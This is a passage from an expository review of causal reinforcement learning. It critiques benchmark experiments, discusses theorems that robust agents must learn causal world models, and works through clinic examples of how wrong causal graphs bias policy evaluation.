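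The learners that trained on the demonstrator's play had the same data and the same masked screen, so that part of the comparison is fair. But the games didn't change between training and testing, so the experiment tests resistance to hidden confounding, not to a shift. It also uses worst-case ranges instead of identified values. The standard network begins to improve from its own play after about three million steps, so at least part of the advantage is faster learning.

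The results table also leaves out a program that simply imitates the demonstrator and an offline learner that avoids rare actions for purely statistical reasons. Both would tend to favor the demonstrator's usual actions, as the cautious network does because of its worst-case assumptions. Without these baselines, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from reasoning about confounders and how much from staying close to a strong player.

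### Eleven environments and four algorithms from the same team

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, the December 2025 survey by Cristiano da Costa Cunha and colleagues, includes the broadest set of experiments. The same team designed all eleven test environments and all four causal algorithms.

Their study of misleading inputs uses CartPole, in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 points. The program normally receives four physical measurements. The team added eight inputs that encode the best action during training and turn into random noise in testing:

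| Version | Causal agent, training | Causal agent, testing | Ordinary agent, training | Ordinary agent, testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pole | 500 | 500 | 416 | 15 |
| Long pole | 487 | 487 | 460 | 23 |
| Heavy pole | 346 | 347 | 490 | 14 |

The causal agent uses the same algorithm as the ordinary agent, with the eight misleading inputs removed by hand and four left. It performs no causal calculation, not even to identify which inputs are misleading. The study does show how badly a learner can fail when a shortcut disappears. It also shows that leaving the shortcut out can lower scores while the shortcut still works. With the heavy pole, the ordinary agent scored 144 points more than the causal agent during that period.

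Another study hides a variable that determines the best behavior and stays fixed throughout an episode. The causal agent uses a network with memory to infer this variable and succeeds 98.7% of the time on average, compared with 74.7% for an ordinary agent without memory. The study doesn't include an ordinary agent with memory, which could also use early clues to guide later actions. In one task, the agent gets twelve hints, each wrong 35% of the time. A majority vote of the hints would be right only about 85% of the time, so the reported 100% accuracy must also come from other evidence, such as the rewards of earlier actions, which an agent can learn from without a causal model.

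The survey's offline study covers drug doses, prices and advertising bids. A hidden variable determines the best action, and the log contains a fairly accurate proxy for it. The causal policy uses the proxy and earns an average reward of 0.71, while the ordinary policy isn't given it and earns 0.43, so the gap again reflects the value of an extra input. The study is the most relevant to this topic because it also tests off-policy evaluation. The causal method roughly halves the average error, from 0.39 to 0.20, but its estimates have a correlation of only about 0.17 with the true values, which is too weak to rank policies reliably.

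In the study of visual changes, the agent trains on clean images and then faces distorted ones. A short period of adaptation raises its score from −43.0 to −13.1 in a car racing game and from −1,227 to −1,101 in a task with a swinging pendulum. The paper lists ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network as a baseline but leaves it out of the results table, so the study shows that adaptation helps but not that causal adaptation is better than ordinary fine-tuning.

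The environments would be more informative if ordinary algorithms received the same inputs and the same memory, and if somebody else chose the shifts.

### Varied training without a graph

The main alternative to an explicit causal model is training the policy under varied conditions. In domain randomization, engineers train a policy in a simulator and change properties such as friction, mass or lighting between runs, so that the policy can't depend on any one setting.

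Training on pooled trial data from both hospitals can produce the stable policy without a graph. If an ordinary learner gets half its data from each hospital, the marker agrees with the disease type in 55% of the pooled patients, and the inherited variant agrees with it in 70%. When the two disagree, the variant is the better guide, so the learner follows it. The learner would do the same for any share of patients tested with the new assay between 2/7 and 6/7.

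But varied training protects only against the variation it includes. If every training patient had been tested with the old assay, the learner would follow the marker. Choosing what to vary in the simulator requires much the same knowledge as choosing where to put the squares in a selection diagram.

A policy that adapts after deployment can do better than any fixed policy. Suppose a doctor at an unfamiliar hospital thinks the two assays are equally likely and starts by following the marker. This fails for 80% of patients under the new assay and 10% under the old one, so each failure multiplies the odds of the new assay by eight. After two failures in a row, the odds are 64 to 1 that the hospital has the new assay. The doctor can then start doing the opposite of what the marker suggests, which cures more patients there than the stable policy does. This depends on quick feedback. If recovery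 took a year to show, the doctor would treat many patients wrongly before finding out.

Causal models can also help an agent adapt. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) gives a theoretical framework in which the agent tracks how likely each possible environment is, along with the current state. The causal model defines the possible shifts. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) studies two variables, one of which causes the other. If a shift changes the distribution of the cause, a model with the arrow in the right direction adapts faster by a large factor, because the effect's mechanism is still correct and only the cause's distribution needs updating.

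The best evidence against explicit graphs comes from Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*. They trained 1,240 world models, which are networks that predict what happens next, on three tasks in which several agents have to coordinate. In one, agents must open a red door and then a blue one. When collecting the training data, they experimented on the agents' own actions by replacing each agent's expert behavior with random actions a fraction σ of the time. An algorithm then estimated a causal graph from the data. Some models used this graph to weight their inputs, while others had no graph. In testing, the agents followed an adversarial policy very different from the experts'.

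More randomness in the training data (a higher σ) reduced the prediction error by up to a factor of about a hundred, while collecting more demonstrations with the same σ made little difference. Better graphs were correlated with lower errors, but only because randomness improved both. Among models trained with the same σ, those without a graph did as well as those with one, as long as they could observe the full state. The graph helped when part of the state was hidden or the layout changed, but a deliberately corrupted graph was worse than none.

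This comparison is well controlled, since both sides use the same data, tasks and seeds. But it mainly measures how well the models predict, not the reward of policies chosen with them. The algorithm also had to estimate the graph, and a correct graph from an expert might have helped more. The model without a graph isn't correlation-driven in the usual sense either, because its training data came partly from random actions. Its success is to be expected if, as Schulte and Poupart argue, an agent can learn causal effects from its own actions without a graph.

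Ghosh and colleagues derive an error bound of order 1/√(Nσⁿ) for N samples and n agents. With four agents, lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.1 requires 5⁴ = 625 times as many samples to keep the same bound. But very high values of σ made the models transfer less well to altered environments. Random actions can also be dangerous outside a simulator, and Ghosh and colleagues advise against using them uniformly without a separate safety layer.

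### What a robust agent must have learned

An agent that isn't given a causal graph by its designers may still have to learn the equivalent. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

The theorem considers an agent that makes a single decision and knows which shift has occurred. It makes these assumptions:

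- The decision doesn't affect any of the environment variables that influence the reward. This excludes most reinforcement learning problems.
- The best policy depends on the environment's distribution, so that some shifts call for a different decision.
- The agent has low regret under every local intervention, which changes a variable's value by a fixed rule such as "set it to 1" or "reverse it", and under every random mixture of such interventions. It must also cope with losing some of its inputs.

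An observer who can see which policy the agent chooses under each shift can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the reward. This assumes that the reward function is known and that the list of environment variables includes all common causes, though the agent need not observe them. The reconstruction fails only in finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes how much the reward varies but never its average.

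The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its mind. Take the disease with two types, where each drug cures only the type with its own number, and suppose the agent observes nothing about the patient. The observer doesn't know how the inherited variant affects the disease type, and finds out as follows:

1. Tell the agent that an intervention has given everyone the variant. It chooses drug 1, so type 1 must now be the more common. Call its unknown share p.
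2. Tell the agent that an intervention has given everyone type 0. It chooses drug 0.
3. Tell the agent that a random fraction q of patients have had the intervention on the variant and the rest have had the intervention on the type. The advantage of drug 1 is q(2p − 1) − (1 − q), which is zero at q = 1/(2p).
4. Vary q and watch for the switch. If it comes at q = 5/7, then p = 0.7.
5. Repeat the procedure with an intervention that removes the variant. The agent now starts with drug 0, and the switch shows that 70% of patients have type 0.

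Setting the variant changes the disease type, so the variant must be a cause of the type. If the type had caused the variant instead, setting the variant would not have changed the agent's choice, even though ordinary records of the two could look the same.

An agent that isn't quite optimal reveals only an approximate model. If its regret can be as high as 0.05, the switch could come anywhere between 0.68 and 0.75, and the observer can conclude only that p is between 0.67 and 0.74. In general, when the regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it, and very weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables to see how errors in the recovered graphs and probabilities depend on the regret. They also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

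The theorem doesn't rule out policies that survive a particular shift without relying on a causal model. For example, following the inherited variant works equally well at both hospitals and requires no knowledge of the assay. But it falls short of the best policy by 0.2 at one hospital and by 0.1 at the other, so it isn't robust in the theorem's sense. An agent has to know how the marker depends on the disease to have low regret under both assays.

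The theorem applies to any agent, regardless of how it was trained, so it also gives no reason to prefer algorithms with an explicit graph. Randomizing a simulator's physics amounts to applying many interventions, and a policy that succeeds under enough of them must have learned the causal structure. The theorem does limit which data can produce such an agent. Data from a single environment often fit X → Y and Y → X equally well. In that case, no algorithm, causal or otherwise, can guarantee low regret under shifts in both variables unless it makes further assumptions or gets data that distinguish the two graphs.

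A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, raises two objections. One is that real agents have to notice a shift through their senses, whereas the agent in the theorem is told about it. Richens and Everitt reply in a footnote that an agent that does well without being told would also do well if told, since it could ignore the information. That is correct, but it doesn't cover agents that observe too little to notice the shift. In the example with the two drugs, the agent observes nothing, so it couldn't have low regret unless someone told it about the interventions.

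The post also objects that the theorem concerns only behavior. The observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but this doesn't show that the agent contains such a model or uses it to decide. Economists can likewise derive a utility function from a person's consistent choices without showing that the person calculates utilities. Richens and Everitt's formal claim that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model is compatible with this objection, but the title of their paper suggests a stronger claim.

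Later work has relaxed several of the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, including agents that make a series of decisions and see only part of the state. This removes a restriction that had excluded most of reinforcement learning. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes low regret on average instead of in the worst case, and allows stochastic policies. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption that the agent is told about the task or shift. Such an agent has only its own history to learn from, so its memory must contain whatever it knows about its current environment.

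*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a parallel result for agents that pursue many different goals in one unchanging environment. Such an agent must have learned how its actions change the state, but it need not know how the variables within a state affect one another. Coping with new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. A policy can achieve every goal it is tested on in its training environment and still lack the knowledge it would need after a shift.

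## What if the causal graph is wrong?

The do-calculus guarantees that a formula is correct only for environments that fit the graph. If the real environment has an arrow that the graph lacks, the formula can give a wrong policy value, and more records won't fix the error.

### One missing arrow

In the front-door clinic, patients on the drug had a recovery rate 0.3 higher than patients off the drug with the same hormone level. The formula attributed this entire difference to fitness because the graph has no direct arrow from drug to recovery.

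Suppose the drug also reduces inflammation, which raises everyone's chance of recovery by d, and fitness accounts for the remaining 0.3 − d. As before, half of the patients are fit and the doctors treat exactly those. With x for the drug, w for a low hormone level and f for fitness, the recovery rate is

0.1 + 0.5w + dx + (0.3 − d)f

In the records x always equals f, so they are the same for every d. If the clinic gives everyone the drug, only half of them are fit, and the recovery rate is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + d + 0.5(0.3 − d) = 0.65 + 0.5d. If it gives nobody the drug, the rate is 0.35 − 0.5d.

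| Direct effect d | Nobody gets the drug | Everybody gets the drug | Effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the graph is right) | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The formula returns the first row in every case. For a policy that gives the drug with probability p, the formula's error is d(0.5 − p), which again is zero at the doctors' rate of 0.5. The error can change the decision. If the side effects are as bad as a 0.4 drop in the recovery rate, a clinic using the formula would withhold the drug. With d = 0.2, that choice lowers the value per patient by 0.1.

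In the lower rows, the formula's 0.30 is still the part of the drug's effect that goes through the hormone. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) describes earlier work that justifies this interpretation in general, under a further assumption about how the same patient would have fared under different treatments. But an evaluator who wants the policy's value needs the whole effect.

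### Too many arrows or too few

Including an arrow that doesn't exist is much less dangerous than omitting one that does. Akbari, Jamshidi and colleagues prove in *Causal Effect Identification in Uncertain Causal Networks* (2022) that a formula valid in a graph is also valid in every graph obtained by deleting arrows from it, because every model that fits the smaller graph also fits the larger one.

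An unnecessary arrow can still prevent the evaluator from getting an answer. If the analyst adds a direct arrow from drug to recovery as a precaution, the drug's value is no longer identifiable. The analyst can then conclude from the records only that the value of treating everyone is between 0.4 and 0.9 and the value of treating nobody is between 0.1 and 0.6. Those ranges contain every row of the table, but they are also consistent with the drug doing harm. If the arrow turns out to be unnecessary, the ranges are still correct, but the analyst could have found the exact values without it.

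This suggests drawing an arrow whenever in doubt, except when the doubt is about direction, because a causal graph can't contain both X → Y and Y → X. Reversing an arrow omits the correct one and adds a wrong one. Freni, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions*, give an example in which a treatment T affects an outcome Y through an intermediate variable, and T and Y both affect a recorded variable C. Setting T to 1 gives Y a mean of 1. An analyst who thinks C is a common cause of T and Y would adjust for it and get −1/3.

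In that example the front-door formula is correct whichever way the arrows at C point. The standard identification algorithm returns a different formula for each graph, and neither formula is correct in the other graph. An analyst who can't decide between the two graphs should therefore use the front-door formula, which needs only one of them to be right. Freni and colleagues' program tests whether a formula is correct in another graph by generating random models that fit that graph and searching for one in which the formula gives the wrong distribution.

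### What data can refute

A graph's missing arrows imply independences that an analyst can test in the recorded data. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (Jeong, Ejaz and colleagues, 2024) gives a graph with seven recorded variables that implies 753 independences, but only five need testing because the other 748 follow from them. The paper's algorithm lists the independences that need testing, and the time it takes to find each new one grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. The number of tests can still be exponential if hidden causes connect many variables.

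The front-door graph would pass any such test because it places no constraints on the records. Bhattacharya and Nabi (2022), in *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints*, point out that its assumptions cannot be tested from the treatment, intermediate variable and outcome alone, but show that a fourth variable, which they call an anchor, can help test them.

Suppose the clinic opens on Mondays and Thursdays. Monday's doctors give the drug to 70% of patients and Thursday's to 30%, and the day affects recovery only through the drug. Among patients with low hormone levels, the analyst finds each day's recovery rates on and off the drug. The analyst then averages the two rates for each day, weighting them by the shares of all that day's patients who were on and off the drug. If the graph is right, the result is the same for both days. If the drug has a direct effect of 0.2,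 the results differ by 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.08.

Unlike an ordinary independence, this one appears only after the analyst reweights the records. *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (2013) gives a systematic procedure for finding such constraints but does not establish whether it finds all of them. A difference between the days would show that something is wrong, but the cause might be the day itself, for instance if Thursday's nurses are better. If the results agree, the analyst must still assume that two influences aren't canceling each other out.

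Experiments can test more, because the do-calculus predicts that certain experiments will have equal results. One of these predictions is a step in the front-door derivation:

P(y | do(x), do(w)) = P(y | do(w))

If the graph is right, giving the drug should make no difference to recovery once the hormone level is set. To check this, the clinic could lower the hormone by injection in a group of volunteers and give the drug to a random half of them. If the graph is right, 75% of each half will recover. If the drug has a direct effect of 0.2, 85% will recover with the drug and 65% without it, and a trial with about 70 volunteers in each half has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a direct effect of 0.05, the trial would need nearly 1,200 volunteers in each half to have the same chance.

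A clinic that can run this trial could also measure the drug's effect directly, so the test is mainly worthwhile if the graph will be used again, for example at hospitals that have only records. Injecting the hormone and letting the doctors decide who gets the drug is cheaper but wouldn't reveal the direct effect, because the recovery rate would be 75% for every d. That trial tests for a different missing arrow, the one between hormone and fitness.

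What an experiment can reveal about the graph also depends on whether the experimenter fixes a variable or only shifts it. Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu (2025), in *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions*, consider a graph X → Z → Y in which a hidden cause links Z with Y. If the experimenter fixes Z, X and Y become independent unless there is also a direct arrow from X to Y. If the experimenter only shifts Z, as a diet might shift a hormone level, X still influences Z. X and Y can remain associated with or without the direct arrow, so the experiment can't distinguish the two graphs.

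Some errors in the graph can't be detected by any available test, as with the coin-tossing and patient-examining teams in the sticker example. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) puts two graphs in the same class if a given set of experiments could produce the same collections of distributions under both. Zhou and colleagues define similar classes for graphs with hidden causes, using equalities that follow from the do-calculus. Passing a test therefore narrows the choice to a class of graphs at best, and any test with a finite sample will miss a weak enough influence.

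### Working with an uncertain graph

One option is to keep the whole class of graphs that fit the records. The FCI algorithm tests the records for independences and returns a partial ancestral graph, a single diagram of the class that leaves some arrow ends undetermined. A policy's value is then identifiable only if every graph in the class gives the same answer, which is a strict requirement. In the clinic for a chronic disease, the association between treatment and recovery is consistent with an arrow from treatment to recovery, a hidden common cause, or both. Treatment 1 has a value of 0.375 with the arrow alone, 0.3 with the hidden cause alone, and anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5 with both.

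An agent that can experiment needs to know less about the graph. Park and Lee list the sets of variables that could be the best to intervene on in at least one graph in the class. If the true graph is in the class, the best action is on the list, and the agent learns the actions' values from its own trials. The graph only shortens the list, so the guarantee is only about which actions to try. If a faulty independence test has produced the wrong class, the best action may be missing.

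Another option is to draw arrows only between groups of variables, such as "medical history" and "treatment", and leave the relations inside each group unspecified. Bareinboim and colleagues mention these clustered diagrams in a footnote. If the policy's value is identifiable from the coarse graph, the formula for it is correct whatever the relations inside the groups are. But each missing arrow is now a stronger assumption, because with ten variables in each of two groups, it excludes a hundred possible influences at once.

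Akbari and colleagues assign each arrow a probability of existing, which can come from experts or statistical tests. In their example, three uncertain arrows have probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, and the effect is identifiable in two candidate graphs. One keeps only the first two of these arrows and has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.049. The other keeps only the third and has probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.081.

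The second graph is more likely, but the first graph's formula is more likely to work. A formula that works for a graph still works if arrows are deleted, so the first graph's formula works whenever the third arrow is absent, which has a probability of 0.1. The second graph's formula works whenever the first two arrows are absent, which has a probability of 0.09. Either formula is more likely than not to be wrong. Finding the best graph by this standard is NP-complete, so Akbari and colleagues also offer approximate methods.

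Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance to each of the three arrows missing from the front-door clinic's graph: the direct arrow from drug to recovery, and the two-headed arrows between drug and hormone and between hormone and recovery. If these doubts are independent, the formula is valid with probability at least 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. This probability doesn't limit the size of the error when the formula is invalid. The doubts may well be related, because a hidden trait that affects the hormone and either the drug or recovery could easily affect all three.

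Sensitivity analysis shows how large the error could be. The analyst assumes a range of strengths for the omitted influence and recalculates the policy's value for each. *Bias and sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounders in linear structural equation models* (2021) gives a simple formula for the bias in an estimate of a treatment's direct effect. The bias is δγ if the hidden cause has the same effect on the outcome at every treatment level and a further additivity condition holds. δ is the difference in the hidden cause's average between treated and untreated patients with the same intermediate value, and γ is the hidden cause's effect on the outcome. The analyst subtracts this bias from the estimate and from both ends of its confidence interval.

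In the front-door clinic, the naive estimate of the direct effect is 0.3, and δ is 1 because every treated patient is fit and no untreated patient is. If fitness raises the recovery rate by 0.1, the direct effect is 0.2. If side effects count as a 0.4 drop, giving the drug is better when the direct effect exceeds 0.1, so fitness must add less than 0.2. The clinic's doctors may be able to judge whether it does, even if they can't say whether a direct arrow exists. If they assume a range for fitness's effect on recovery, the resulting range for the policy's value is valid if the true effect lies in the assumed range.

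### Learning the graph while acting

An agent that already runs experiments can use the results to correct its graph. *Learning by Doing* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. Its agent repairs a simulated communication network with 50 devices and 18 types of alarm, in which one fault can trigger others. The agent estimates which alarms trigger which by observing what changes after each repair, then uses this graph to limit its choices to likely root causes.

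The learned graph's F1 score, which combines the share of its arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that it found, rose from 0.64 for a graph learned from 2,000 observations to about 0.84. It reached the same level from a random start. Averaged over four random seeds, the agents also cleared the alarms in fewer steps than the same algorithms without a graph.

The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. It assumes that there are no hidden confounders, which sets aside the main difficulty in evaluating policies from logs. Cai and colleagues also give a bound on how much value the agent loses through errors in its graph:

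loss ≤ R_max / (1 − γ)² × (actions that one graph allows and the other excludes + actions that both allow)

The two counts add up to the number of actions that at least one graph allows, so their sum is at least 1 even if the learned graph is perfect. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is at least 100, but the values of two policies can differ by at most 10, so the bound guarantees nothing about the policy's value.

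Later work gets stronger guarantees for simpler problems. *Causal Bandit Over Unknown Graphs* (2025) assumes linear effects and looks for the single variable with the largest effect on the reward. It combines the agent's experiments with observational data by adjusting for common causes, whereas a standard bandit algorithm would use only the experiments on each variable. Another 2025 method for linear models controls the risk of missing an arrow, which is the harmful kind of mistake.

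An agent may not need to learn the graph to earn high rewards. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2025) proves that learning the graph can conflict with earning rewards. In the paper's example, every variable is 0 unless the agent intervenes, and the reward depends on k of them. Setting those k variables to 1 earns the reward but also switches all the others to 1, so the agent can't tell which ones mattered. To find out, it has to try combinations that earn nothing. If an agent identifies the reward's causes as reliably as it would by experimenting uniformly, its total losses must grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

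The example is deliberately extreme. Shahverdikondori and colleagues expect a weaker conflict if every variable sometimes changes by itself, because the agent then learns about the causes while it collects rewards. In their experiments, algorithms that never try to recover the graph cut losses by up to a factor of 20 compared with existing methods. The guarantee covers the total reward lost during learning and, like the alarm study, assumes no hidden variables. The guarantee doesn't help an evaluator who has only a log and can't experiment.

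### Can anyone know the graph?

Akbari and colleagues call the requirement of a correct graph restrictive. They argue that observational data can't determine the graph and that the statistical tests used to learn one make mistakes. Shahverdikondori and colleagues think the graph is more likely to be unknown in practice. The front-door graph has attracted particular criticism, and Bhattacharya and Nabi cite several authors who doubt its assumptions, including the economist Guido Imbens. A typical objection is that a common cause of smoking and heart disease may also affect blood pressure, which would make blood pressure unsuitable as the intermediate variable. Bhattacharya and Nabi also cite studies in which front-door estimates were reasonable despite likely hidden confounding, though real applications remain few.

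Defenders of causal graphs reply that evaluators make such assumptions whether or not they draw a graph. Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*, argue that an explicit graph shows which values the data can identify and where an experiment is needed. It also lets human experts contribute by describing how the data arose and warning of likely confounding. Bareinboim and colleagues add that most of the reinforcement learning literature assumes that what the agent knows about the environment matches the environment itself.

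This is a good reply to anyone who prefers ordinary off-policy evaluation, which also assumes that a two-headed arrow is absent. It is less convincing to someone who prefers a randomized trial, or a range that holds whether or not the disputed arrows are present. Neither side has shown how often the graphs experts draw are right, and Jeong and colleagues say that tools for testing causal models are lacking.

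The dispute matters less for systems that people built. A program can base its choices only on the inputs it reads, so its code shows which arrows lead into the action. In a simulator the whole graph is known, so Cai and colleagues could score the graphs their agents learned against it. Zhou and colleagues note that experimenters can set variables directly in computer systems, whereas in biology they can often only shift them.

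A causal graph that is correct for a simulator may be wrong for the real network. For example, two devices in the real network may share a power supply that nobody modeled, which gives their alarms a hidden common cause.
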